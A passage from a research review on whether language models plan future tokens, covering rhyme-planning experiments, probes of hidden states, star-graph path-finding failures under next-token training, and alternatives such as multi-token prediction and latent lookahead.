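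Maar and colleagues tried steering Gemma models at the line break toward one of two words with the same rhyme, "night" or "light". The probability of the target word changed by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. Changing the rhyming sound was much easier, so these models seem to carry forward a sound more reliably than a specific word. Maar and colleagues suspect that planning for specific words develops in larger models.

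### Small models under a harder test

Jacopin looked for Haiku's mechanism in four base models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He gave them the first three lines of a four-line poem, activated features for a chosen word at the last line break, and sampled the fourth line.

The intervention strongly affected the first word of the line instead of the rhyme word at the end. In Gemma 2 2B, activating a feature for "around" made "around" the first word in 703 of 720 samples, compared with none of 720 without the intervention. One such line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends in the poem's original rhyme. When Jacopin also suppressed the original rhyme's features, the chosen word appeared in 1,545 lines across all the models and came first in 1,540 of them.

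In Gemma 2 2B, the intervention raised the number of lines ending in the same sound as "around" from 21 to 38 out of 720. But many of these lines also began with "around", so the model may have been repeating the inserted word. When Jacopin counted only lines without "around", the number fell from 17 to zero.

Jacopin searched for features that directly promote a given word, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced features back from a word the model had chosen. His search could therefore miss a plan stored in some other form. To avoid this, he took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line and copied the entire hidden state at the line break from one to the other, at every layer. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying. The experiment was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4%.

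This is good evidence against a plan at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, the only model in that last test. It is also consistent with Nainani and colleagues' finding that the model rhymes without a plan. However, the model ended its line with the poem's rhyme in only 220 of 720 unsteered samples in the first experiment. A model that rhymes so unreliably isn't a good one to search for a plan, and the result is weak evidence about larger models.

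### How much depends on the models

Much of the disagreement about small models comes from different definitions of planning. Maar and colleagues find planning at 1 billion parameters because they accept steering at the last word as evidence of it. Ma and Rui find an active planning site at the line break in only one of their 14 models, though they could also change the rhyme by steering at the last word in nearly all of them. The two studies' measurements agree where they overlap, with both finding a strong effect at the line break in Gemma-3 27B but not in the Qwen3 or Llama-3 models.

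Some differences between models remain when the method is the same. Gemma-3 27B uses the line break and Llama-3 70B doesn't, so size alone can't explain the difference. Gemma models treat the line break as a separate token, while Qwen and Llama models merge it with the comma before it. That alone can't explain the difference either, because smaller Gemma-3 models have the same tokens as the 27B model but don't use the line break. Ma and Rui leave open whether the cause is the model's design or its training.

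The gap between Haiku and the open models is harder to explain. Haiku may plan more because of its size or fine-tuning. It may also look more capable because Lindsey and colleagues used a much larger set of features and reported their clearest cases, while the open-model studies averaged over many couplets. Running Hanna and Ameisen's altered-line test on Haiku would help settle this, but only Anthropic could do it.

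Anthropic's later paper *Natural Language Autoencoders*, published in May 2026, trains one language model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the hidden state from the description. When Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, was part-way through a couplet, the descriptions of its hidden states indicated that it already planned to end the rhyme with "rabbit".

Like a probe, a description alone may reveal information that the model doesn't use. Anthropic therefore also edited some descriptions and converted them back into hidden states. The blog essay *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that this changed the model's output in specific examples, which is causal evidence for those cases. The essay also warns that the descriptions can contain false claims and depend on which layer the researchers examine. The rhyme result suggests that Haiku isn't the only model that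 chooses a rhyming word early, but one couplet can't show how often Opus 4.6 does this or how much of the line it prepares.

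## How far ahead hidden states predict the text

A rhyming couplet fixes the sound of one later word in advance. Most text has no such constraint, so researchers have also studied how much information hidden states generally contain about a model's later output, and how far ahead it extends. Most have trained probes, which show only that the later text can be predicted from a hidden state. A few have tested for storage by moving a hidden state into an unrelated text and checking whether the model can use the information there. Fewer still have tested for causal use by changing the hidden state and checking whether the later text changes.

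### Several tokens from one hidden state

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J writes "New York". They asked whether the hidden state at "in", where the model predicts "New", also contains "York".

At a middle layer, a linear probe could predict the token two places ahead about a quarter of the time. Pal and colleagues did better by having GPT-J decode its own hidden state. They ran the model on a separate prompt of ten trainable vectors, replaced the hidden state at the end of that prompt with the one from "in", and had GPT-J continue from there. They trained only the ten vectors, not the model, to bring out as much information about later tokens as possible.

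Using hidden states from the middle layers, this method recovered the token two places ahead just over 48% of the time. A baseline that used only how often pairs of words occur together was right 20.1% of the time. The middle layers worked best for later tokens, and the last layer for the next one.

The 48% figure applies to fairly predictable text, because Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. They also supplied the token in between, so GPT-J already had "New" when it had to produce "York". Accuracy rose with GPT-J's confidence in its next token, from 26% when that confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%. Accuracy on names of several tokens was slightly lower, at 44%, so long names weren't responsible for the result.

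This is evidence that the hidden state stores information about later words, because GPT-J could use that information once it was transplanted. It isn't evidence that the model uses the information in the original sentence, where it can attend to "Madison Square Garden" again after writing "New" and may get "York" from there.

Kim and Lee based their article probe on this method and were similarly selective. Ma and Rui ran a less selective test as a comparison for their work on rhymes. They had three models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, GPT-J's training text. For each layer, they trained linear probes to predict the token a given number of places ahead. The probes' accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens, they did no better at any layer than a baseline that used only how common each token was. In couplets, the rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average,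 and probes at the line break predicted it far better.

Randomness can't explain the failure at eight tokens, because the models always chose the most likely token, so each passage had only one possible continuation. But the test could have missed some information. With 1,000 training passages and a very large vocabulary, a linear probe has trouble finding weak signals. The probe also has to predict the exact token, and a model might represent the subject of its next sentence without representing the eighth word.

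### Attributes of a whole answer

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked for this less exact kind of information. They took a model's hidden states at the end of a prompt, before it had written anything, and trained small neural networks to predict six attributes of the coming answer:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
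- which animal would appear in a story
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether it would rightly accept or reject a factual claim

They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions. The probes predicted all six attributes better than chance in both versions. For Qwen2-7B, the correlation between predicted and actual answer length was 0.85 in the tuned version and 0.51 in the base version. The number of reasoning steps was about equally predictable in both versions. Next-token training alone therefore seems to produce some of this information, though tuning makes answer length easier to predict.

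Dong and colleagues call this planning, but a prompt contains many clues to its answer. A request for a detailed essay usually gets a long reply, and a hard problem usually takes many steps. A probe could learn such regularities from any good summary of the prompt, even if the model never used them to decide what to write. When the researchers tested the length probe on prompts from a different collection, its correlation fell to 0.57 for the tuned Qwen2-7B and 0.29 for the base version, so some of what the probe had learned was evidently specific to the first collection.

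### Replacing the probed states

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the animal a model adds to a story depends on the hidden states that reveal it. They gave each model the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories and asked it to add one sentence introducing a new animal. They kept the cases with the four most common animals, usually at least 600 cases, and trained the same kind of probe that Dong and colleagues used. The probe worked well on Llama-3 8B and nearly as well on the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 models. It scored below 0.5 out of 1 on the other Qwen-3 models.

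But swapping in the hidden states from a prompt that had led to a different animal produced that animal in fewer than 10% of cases. The animal changed at all in fewer than 30%. The swap covered every layer, so it would have replaced any choice stored at the last position of the prompt.

Even so, not all of those changes indicate a stored choice, because copying the last position at every layer also forces the model to begin with the first token of its response to the second prompt. A different opening can lead to a different animal.

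The probe is still accurate, but this result leaves little reason to call what it detects a plan. If a story begins at a pond, a frog is likely to appear later, and a probe can learn to predict this from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. When the model later has to name an animal, it can attend to the pond again and produce "frog" without having chosen it earlier.

The check covers only one of the six attributes, and Llama-3 8B, the only model both teams tested, responded to the swap more than the others. Hidden states at the end of a prompt could still help determine, for example, the length of an answer, but Dong and colleagues' probes can't show that they do, and no comparable swap has tested it.

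### The next paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) studied an intermediate distance, one paragraph ahead, in *ParaScopes*. They saved the hidden states of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at the break between two paragraphs and tried to reconstruct the second paragraph from those states.

One method placed the saved states in an otherwise blank prompt and let the model write. The other used a trained linear map to convert the states into the code of a separate program, which turned the code back into text. To put the results on a scale, the researchers also had the model continue from a blank prompt plus the first few tokens of the real paragraph. They measured how similar in meaning each reconstruction was to the original, where identical texts score 1:

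| Source of the text | Similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Saved states in a blank prompt | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| Saved states through the trained map | 0.55 |
| Full preceding text | 0.82 |

The hidden states at the break carried as much information about the coming paragraph as roughly five of its tokens. They conveyed its subject better than its content. The trained map produced text in at least a related general field 76% of the time. It matched the original in moderate detail only 3% of the time, compared with 15% for the blank-prompt method.

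The blank-prompt method involves no training, so it can't have learned correlations between contexts and paragraphs. It provides evidence that the hidden state stores information about the coming paragraph, but it doesn't show that the model used that information to write the original text. Five tokens is also not much, since the state at the break must already contain a prediction of the first one, and an opening word can reveal a good deal about the subject.

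The model seems to acquire this information late. Pochinkov and colleagues had Gemma 2 9B write pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain followed by Mayan architecture, and decoded the hidden states token by token. The decoded text's average similarity to the second paragraph was only 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The model may look up the next topic only when it is needed, much as the larger Qwen-3 models look back for a rhyme near the end of a line.

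The evidence was weaker still for whole documents. A linear map that predicted an outline of the answer from the hidden states at the end of the prompt usually got the subject roughly right, but a reader could normally infer the subject from the prompt alone. Only 24% of the predicted outlines shared even minimal detail with the real one.

### Comparing hidden states with the text itself

One objection to all these probes is that the text so far might predict later text as well as the hidden states do. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* by giving a separate predictor the same text but not the model's hidden states.

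Four open models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, each wrote 500 long stories. Another language model divided the stories into 23,355 events and labelled each event by whether it changed a character's thoughts or feelings, a relationship between characters, or the outside world. An event could have more than one label. At the end of each event, probes predicted the labels of later events.

In every model, the probes did better than the base rates for at least four events ahead, which is about a third of the roughly 12 events in an average story. The rival predictor used numerical summaries of the text so far, produced by a separate Google model. The hidden states clearly beat it for the next event in all four models, but not for any later event. Their advantage over the base rates further ahead could therefore come from information already in the text. For example, a quarrel between two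 characters makes a later change in their relationship likely, whether or not the model has planned one.

The comparison depends on how good the text summaries are. A stronger text-only predictor might also match the hidden states on the next event, and a better probe might increase the hidden states' advantage.

Jung and colleagues then tried to steer the stories. They took the direction that their probe used to predict changes in relationships and added it to the hidden states of OLMo, one of the four models, at every token. At one of the higher strengths, this raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting the direction lowered it by 24. In Gemma, steering either way failed to control the share, although the probe was at least as accurate overall as in OLMo, and strong steering mostly damaged the text.

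The OLMo result is causal evidence that constantly pushing a model's hidden state can change the kind of story it writes, but not that the state at the end of one event normally determines the next event. Testing that would require changing the state at a single point, as Hanna and Ameisen did with the animals.

### Measuring a horizon with compressed codes

A probe's accuracy depends partly on the probe, which makes it a poor ruler for comparing distances. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, replaced probes with a measure from information theory. They trained a network to compress all of a model's hidden states for the text so far into one of a limited number of codes. Another network did the same for the final hidden state behind each token that the model went on to write. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together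 and calculated their mutual information:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here a and b are the two codes, and the sum covers all pairs. If the codes are independent, p(a, b) equals p(a) p(b), so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero. If each side has two equally likely codes and one always determines the other, the total is one bit. Because compression discards information, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared values only within an experiment and did not treat them as absolute amounts of planning.

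Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small transformers on two artificial tasks. In the first, the models completed sentences from an invented grammar, where the next token depends mostly on nearby ones. The mutual information between the hidden states and the text was highest for the first token written and fell to about a fifth of that ten tokens later. In the second, the models had to find a route between two points in a small network. The information about later steps stayed high, and on short routes it was greater for the second intermediate point than for the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal. A simpler possibility is that the model narrows down the last step from the prompt, which lists the goal's neighbours, without tracing the route.

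How far ahead the hidden states predicted the text thus depended more on the task than on the training method. Models trained to predict several future tokens from one position (multi-token prediction) showed no consistent difference from models trained only to predict the next token.

Each puzzle had two correct routes and a decoy route. When a model trained to predict the next token solved a short puzzle, its codes shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct route it didn't use as with the decoy. On longer puzzles, which it solved only 60% of the time, the ratio was 1.45.

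The model may not have considered both routes. *Before the Choice* (2026) cautions that alternatives can show up in a hidden state because the model has stored relations in its environment, because it has worked out where they lead, or because a decoder has learned to reconstruct them. The prompt in these puzzles lists the connections that make up the unused route, so storing the list would preserve some information about that route. Storage alone probably doesn't explain why the decoy fared so much worse. The model may have given more weight to connections near the goal, which would favour both correct routes without requiring it to follow either to the end. The codes can't distinguish these possibilities without an intervention.

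For natural text, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured how far back a model's predictions are related to its earlier computations. They divided the preceding text into blocks of 16 tokens and compared the codes for each block with those for the next few predictions. The most recent block was the most informative, largely because of its final token, though earlier blocks still contributed. These results do not show how far ahead models plan in ordinary prose.

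### Foresight during chain-of-thought reasoning

Many recent models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. If a model's hidden states contained the whole solution from the start, the model would have little need for the written steps. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a solution by training probes on hidden states throughout the reasoning in 12 tasks.

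They studied Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. They expected the smaller model to show the most foresight because they had trained it on these tasks with reinforcement learning, which gave it short, orderly chains of thought.

In the clearest task, the prompt contained a string of digits and the model had to say whether a certain digit occurred an even or odd number of times. The models went through the string one digit at a time. For most of this process, the probe predicted the answer no better than chance. In the smaller model, it was right 51% of the time just after the second-to-last digit and 97% just after the last. At the earlier point, the model had only one digit left to check, which was already in the prompt, but it apparently hadn't checked it yet.

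The failure at the beginning of the reasoning is less surprising. Both models answered this question almost at random when they had to reply at once, so they couldn't compute the result in a single pass and had no answer to store before they wrote out the steps.

On questions of common sense and general knowledge, the probe could often predict the answer within the first few tokens. Its predictions were less accurate than the answers the same model gave without any reasoning, and much less accurate than those it gave after reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a rough impression of the answer and not the result of a plan, though an imperfect probe could also explain part of the gap in accuracy. They could still use the signal to shorten responses. When its confidence was high enough, they had Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning, which it could do on 16% of the common-sense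 questions. Across all the tasks, this lowered accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points.

They also predicted the next eight tokens of the reasoning. In the smaller model, the right token was among the top five predictions more than half the time for the next two tokens. Accuracy then declined, though more slowly where the reasoning followed a fixed pattern, as in the digit-counting task. Qwen3-32B, whose chains of thought are longer and less regular, was much harder to predict.

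The early hidden states generally gave poor estimates of how long the reasoning would be. The estimates were better for digit counting, but only because longer strings take longer to count and the prompt shows the string's length. When the model had to follow a path between two points, the length of the reasoning depended on the path instead of the prompt's length, and the estimates were unreliable. This supports the suspicion that the length probes of Dong and colleagues relied on clues in the prompt.

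All of this evidence is about prediction, since Xu and colleagues didn't change the hidden states to see whether the reasoning changed. A probe's failure also can't prove that information is absent. But the sudden jump at the last digit shows that the probe could read the answer as soon as the model had it, so the same answer probably wasn't present earlier in a similar form.

### A Bayesian explanation of short horizons

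The proof by Blondel and colleagues implies that an ideal next-token predictor takes every possible continuation into account. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) therefore find it puzzling that hidden states predict only the next few tokens.

Their answer treats a plan as a guess about the whole response, s, given the prompt, I:

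P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) × P(s)

P(s) is the probability the model assigns to the response in general, and P(I | s) is how well the response fits the prompt. Yan and colleagues argue that text written by people differs subtly from text a model would write, so the model's estimate of which responses fit a human prompt is uncertain. The model starts with a plan based mostly on which responses are likely in general. As its own words fill the context, the uncertainty shrinks and the plan shifts towards one that fits the prompt. Hidden states from early in the response then predict later tokens poorly, because the plan has changed.

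This may be less puzzling than it seems. A model can take every continuation into account without favouring one of them. If a thousand continuations are plausible, even an ideal predictor can't reliably predict the eighth word.

Yan and colleagues tested their account on two small models, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen. In the first experiment, each model wrote 69 sequences of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults. A regression on the hidden states predicted nearby guesses better than distant ones. At a fixed distance of eight tokens, the fit improved over the sequence, eventually explaining nearly 80% of the variation for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen.

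That matches the account, but it could also happen without planning. The models always chose the most likely token, which can make a model repeat itself, and repetitive text is easy to predict even if the model has no plan. Each regression at a fixed position also used thousands of dimensions to fit only 69 sequences, which makes a close fit easier.

In the second experiment, the models saw 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and continued the series. They then continued a series made up only of the 64 numbers they had generated. If human or external text disturbs a model's plan, its first new number should be closer to the true average in the second case. For Llama, the two cases differed significantly at five of the seven averages tested. At three of these, its first new number was closer to the true average in the second case. When the true average was 10, for example, the number rose from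 about −2 in the first case to 9 in the second. At the other two averages, it was further away in the second case. For Qwen, none of the seven differences was significant.

This second experiment measured only what the models wrote, so it tells us more about bias in their output than about plans in their hidden states. Neither experiment involved an intervention. Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that lists of numbers may be a poor guide to ordinary prose, where a change of plan would be much harder to detect.

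## Path-finding puzzles that next-token training fails to teach

In ordinary text, even a rough guess about what comes later can improve a prediction. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle where a rough guess doesn't help, because a model has to work out the whole answer before it can predict the first token. Next-token training strongly rewards working out the answer, but the models they trained didn't learn to do it.

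### A puzzle with one real choice

The puzzle uses a star graph, in which several separate arms lead out from a central point. Each point, or node, has a number. Suppose that node 3 is the centre and there are two arms:

3 → 8 → 2 → 7

3 → 5 → 9 → 6

The prompt lists the links in random order, followed by the start and the goal:

5 9 | 2 7 | 3 8 | 9 6 | 3 5 | 8 2 / 3 7 =

The correct answer is "3 8 2 7". The model's only real choice comes after the 3, where it has to write 8 or 5. Both are linked to 3, so the model can't choose between them without finding out which arm ends at 7. The easiest way to find out is to work backwards from 7. The link "2 7" leads to 2, and "8 2" then leads to 8.

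After 8, the model has no more choices to make, because the only link from 8 leads to 2 and the only link from 2 leads to 7. Teacher forcing gives the model the true earlier nodes during training, so it can predict every node after the first choice by looking up a single link. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

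A model that uses the shortcut and guesses the arm has a loss of 0.69 nats at the first choice and almost none afterwards. That first loss is more than twice the 0.30 nats per article in the earlier made-up example, so a weak incentive can't explain why models fail to find the path. The training signal from later tokens doesn't help, because the shortcut already predicts those tokens correctly.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the remaining loss gives the model little to learn from. To choose the first node, the model has to chain several lookups, and one wrong lookup makes the final answer no better than a guess. Getting most of the chain right therefore doesn't lower the loss. If each of four steps had 10 possible operations, the model would have to search 10,000 combinations with no sign that it was getting closer.

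This argument assumes that the model learns each step separately. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that a model inclined to repeat one operation at every step would have only 10 possibilities to try. Their case that models fail in practice therefore depends mainly on experiments.

### Accuracy with and without the shortcut

The experiments used a small transformer trained from scratch, the already trained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a model with a different design from a transformer. Each model trained on 200,000 graphs of one shape and then had to solve new graphs of the same shape with different numbering. The models fitted nearly all the training sets perfectly, but on new graphs they did no better than picking an arm at random.

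The table gives the percentage of new graphs that GPT-2 Large solved after each kind of training. Arm lengths include the central node.

| Graph | Ordinary training | First choice only | Path reversed | True prefix hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10.3 | 10.4 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 3.5 | 4.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
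| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 49.2 | 50.4 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

To check that the models were using the shortcut, the researchers gave them a randomly chosen first node. On every shape except the one with 20 arms, the models followed that node's arm to its end in over 95% of cases, even when it led away from the goal.

In the "first choice only" runs, the model had to output only the node after the centre, so it had no later nodes to predict and no use for the shortcut, but it still failed. The shortcut therefore doesn't seem to interfere directly with learning the first choice. It does harm by preventing the model from learning about the path when it trains on the later nodes. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) uses this version of the puzzle to study how many steps of hidden planning models can discover.

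Writing the path in reverse, as "7 2 8 3", makes the puzzle easy. Each node on the way back has only one predecessor, so the model can write the answer by looking up one link at a time.

In the last column, the researchers replaced the true earlier nodes with identical placeholder tokens, both in training and when the model answered. The model had to predict every node from the prompt alone, so to get the first node right it had to work out the path in its hidden states before writing anything. On five-arm graphs, accuracy rose first for the nodes nearest the goal, which suggests that GPT-2 Large learned to work backwards. Reinforcement learning also trains a model without showing it the true answer, by scoring what the model itself writes.

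Hiding the prefix also makes training harder. Trained this way, the small transformer solved only the simplest graphs, and Mamba solved none. In most failed cases, the models couldn't even fit the training data.

Other researchers have reproduced the failure. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) trained small transformers 11 times for each number of arms from two to five, and none learned the original task. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) found that an ordinary autoregressive model was only as accurate as guessing. Diffusion models, which can fill in an answer in any order, reached nearly perfect accuracy on the same graphs, though some training runs stalled.

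### An ideal predictor and a trained one

The prompt determines the answer, so an ideal next-token predictor would give 8 a probability of 1. Blondel and colleagues' proof implies that it would have to take the later nodes into account. This is consistent with the star graph, which shows that gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of a model's weights, can fail to find the ideal predictor.

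The transformer architecture doesn't cause this failure. GPT-2 Large could find the path in a single pass after training with a hidden prefix, and Frydenlund proved that a transformer can in theory solve the task. More text of the same kind wouldn't obviously help, because the shortcut works on any number of graphs.

The argument about "a" and "an" extends a conclusion about the ideal predictor to the trained one without justification. That step assumes training will correct avoidable errors, but on graphs with two arms, a model makes an avoidable error half the time and training doesn't correct it.

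### Teaching the search in smaller pieces

Changing the prompt can remove the failure. Frydenlund first simplified the prompt by listing each arm's links together and in order. Small transformers then learned two-arm graphs in every run but five-arm graphs in only 9% of runs. When the start and goal also came before the list, so that the models could use the goal while reading the links, they learned graphs with up to five arms in every run.

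That success is weak evidence of path-finding, because keeping each arm together creates a new shortcut. All the arms have the same length, so the first node is always a fixed distance before the goal in the list. Frydenlund (2025) pointed this out in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then went back to shuffling the links, put the question first, and generated fresh graphs throughout training. Ordinary training still failed, even on graphs with only nine nodes.

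Several changes made small graphs learnable while keeping teacher forcing:

- hiding or replacing some of the true earlier nodes
- training on arms with side branches, then testing on plain stars
- sometimes giving the model a different node on the correct arm instead of the one at its end
- mixing arms of different lengths

Frydenlund argues that each change breaks the search into smaller tasks. In the example graph, a model asked for the path from 3 to 2 needs to step back only once, from 2 to 8. After learning that, it can learn the two steps back from 7. When the goal or the arm length varies, the shortcut is still available for the later nodes, so a model can learn the search without losing the shortcut.

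This corrects part of Bachmann and Nagarajan's diagnosis, but it fits their argument about the search. A chain of four lookups is hard to learn all at once because the model gets no training signal for learning only some of them. Including puzzles that need only one or two lookups provides that signal.

Frydenlund also questions whether the puzzle measures planning. In 80 runs, the model first had to match each arm's first node with its last. It could identify the correct node to start from but usually failed to follow the arm to the other end, even though this required no choice between arms. The model solved the task in only 4 of these runs. The main difficulty may therefore be piecing together an arm from scattered links.

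None of the changes worked reliably as the graphs grew. Varying the goal succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs under conditions closer to the original experiment, with a fixed training set and the question at the end. The results show that next-token training can teach the task, but not that it teaches path-finding well.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Another approach changes what the model has to predict. Multi-token prediction adds output layers, or heads, that predict tokens further ahead. At the start of the answer in the example graph, one head has to predict 8 and another has to predict 2 without seeing the 8. The second head can't find 2 by looking up the link from 8, so the model has to use the goal. Developers usually drop the extra heads after training, and the model writes one token at a time as before.

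In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested path-finding on graphs with two arms of five nodes. Models trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% accuracy however many examples they saw. Training models to predict one additional future token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples.

To explain the difference, they analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on an even smaller graph, with arms such as 3 → 8 → 7 and 3 → 5 → 6. The prompt ends with the goal, 7, followed by the start, 3. Training on one extra token produces the solution as follows:

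1. The extra head has to predict 7, the token after next. Since 7 always comes just before the last token of the prompt, the first layer learns to attend to the previous token.
2. The first layer does this at every position. At the 7 in the link "8 7", it therefore retrieves 8.
3. The second layer learns to attend from the end of the prompt to the 7 in that link. There it finds the 8, which is the correct next node.

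The first layer can learn this because the extra head reads from it directly. In ordinary training, the first layer gets feedback only through the second layer, which at first averages over all positions. The correct answer, 8, appears somewhere in the list of links but never just before the last token. Training therefore pushes the first layer to attend to the rest of the list rather than to the previous token, which is the opposite of what the solution requires.

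Huang and colleagues proved this under strong simplifications, including fixing some of the weights and training the two layers one after the other. The proof also relies on the goal being in a convenient place in the prompt. But they found a similar attention pattern in a standard eight-layer transformer on graphs with five arms of five nodes, so the mechanism isn't limited to the simplified model.

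They also used binary trees, where the path forks at every step before the goal. Following a link no longer identifies the next node, and models with ordinary training began to learn, improving with more data and parameters. This also fits Frydenlund's explanation, because the forks near the goal require only a short search and can prepare a model for the earlier ones. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, so its advantage can't come only from blocking the shortcut.

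The advantage varied with the task. In Countdown, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, training on seven tokens at a time raised accuracy from 60.3% to 64.9%. On a logic task where a model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5%. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues had measured horizons on path-finding and found no consistent difference between the two kinds of training.

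### Summaries, extra steps and rearranged text

Predicting one or two extra tokens may not be enough when the useful information comes much later. In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on two-arm graphs with path lengths of six and eight. Multi-token prediction did poorly on both and couldn't solve the longer paths even with four extra heads. Huang and colleagues got their perfect score on shorter paths. Path length probably explains much of the difference, although the training setups also differed.

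Mahajan and colleagues instead gave the model one extra head that predicts a summary of the rest of the text. In the simplest version, the head predicts which tokens will appear, regardless of their order. For the example graph, it must predict 2 and 7 before the model writes 8. Models trained this way solved every test graph at both lengths.

A list of future tokens is less useful when many of them are irrelevant to the next prediction. Mahajan and colleagues therefore also trained a second model to read text from right to left. The extra head learns to reproduce this model's hidden state, which should contain mainly the information that helps predict the next token.

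Noci and colleagues instead give the model more computation before it writes. In their method, latent lookahead, the model feeds its hidden state back in as an extra input several times. They train the first of these extra states to predict the next token, the second to predict the token after that, and so on. The extra states can all attend to one another, so the prediction for a later token can change the prediction for an earlier one. In a sudoku, for example, the first blank might allow 1 or 3, but a later blank might allow only 3 and so force the first to be 1.

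The experiments tested the method with two-layer transformers on four kinds of puzzle. In one of them, ProsQA, the model must identify which of two points in a network can be reached from a starting point. For comparison, some models had the same number of extra tokens, but those tokens weren't trained to predict the future.

| Puzzle | Ordinary training | Extra tokens only | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
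| 4×4 sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The improvement on 9×9 sudoku is large, but on mazes it amounts to about six puzzles out of 200. Adding layers didn't help as much, and an ordinary transformer with 32 layers solved only 80% of the small sudokus. The gains from multi-token prediction levelled off as the number of predicted tokens grew, while those from latent lookahead continued.

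These gains are weaker evidence about the training objective than the star-graph results, because latent lookahead also gives the model extra computation when it answers. Noci and colleagues found that repeated internal steps helped even without the intermediate predictions, though less than the full method.

*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) keeps the usual architecture and next-token training but rearranges the training text so that information from later in the text appears earlier. In the star graph, for example, the text could give node 2 before the answer "3 8 2 7". The model would then learn to step back from 7 to 2 and from 2 to 8 as two separate predictions. The method, Trelawney, improved results on planning, algorithmic reasoning and story generation, and it also lets a model write out a long-term goal first. Like path reversal, it suggests that next-token training can teach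 a model to search when the text contains the steps in a helpful order. But a model that writes down its goal first needs to plan less in its hidden states.

### How ordinary text differs

Choosing "a" or "an" should be easier to learn than the star graph, because even a vague idea of the coming noun helps. Teacher forcing also reveals much less of the answer. After "Someone who handles financial records is an", the model still has to infer "accountant" to predict the next token. Training therefore teaches it to identify the noun, even if it ignored the noun when choosing the article. It then only has to learn to identify the noun one token earlier, which Hanna and Ameisen's smaller models seem not to have done.

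Language models also store much of their knowledge in their weights, whereas each star-graph prompt contains new, arbitrary links. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) tested a version in which every example came from the same large graph, so that the model could memorise it. After next-token training on 75% of the paths, both a transformer and Mamba found paths to unseen goals with up to 100% accuracy, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Next-token training can therefore succeed or fail on the same kind of graph, depending on whether the links are in the weights or the prompt.

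Stories may be closer to the original puzzle. Bachmann and Nagarajan imagine one in which Bob betrays his friend Alex and later turns out to be a double agent. The story's author had to plan the revelation before writing the betrayal. A model could learn to predict the revelation from the earlier events without learning how the planned revelation shaped them. They conjecture that such a model would write arbitrary twists and then invent contrived explanations for them.

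They didn't test this and say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. Frydenlund expects the failure to matter much less in complex tasks, because small changes were enough to make the star graph learnable. That is also an extrapolation, but ordinary text contains dependencies of many lengths, and the short ones could help a model learn the longer ones.

Mahajan and colleagues provide some evidence from models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of mostly web text and code. The table compares ordinary training, multi-token prediction with one extra head, and prediction of the right-to-left model's summary. For mathematics and code, a problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct.

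| Test | Next token | Multi-token | Future summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 71.8% | 73.6% | 76.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 53.1% | 55.2% | 55.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.6% | 67.8% | 70.5% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 34.2% | 30.9% | 35.1% |
| MBPP (programming) | 65.7% | 67.2% | 68.3% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 47.8% | 54.1% | 54.1% |

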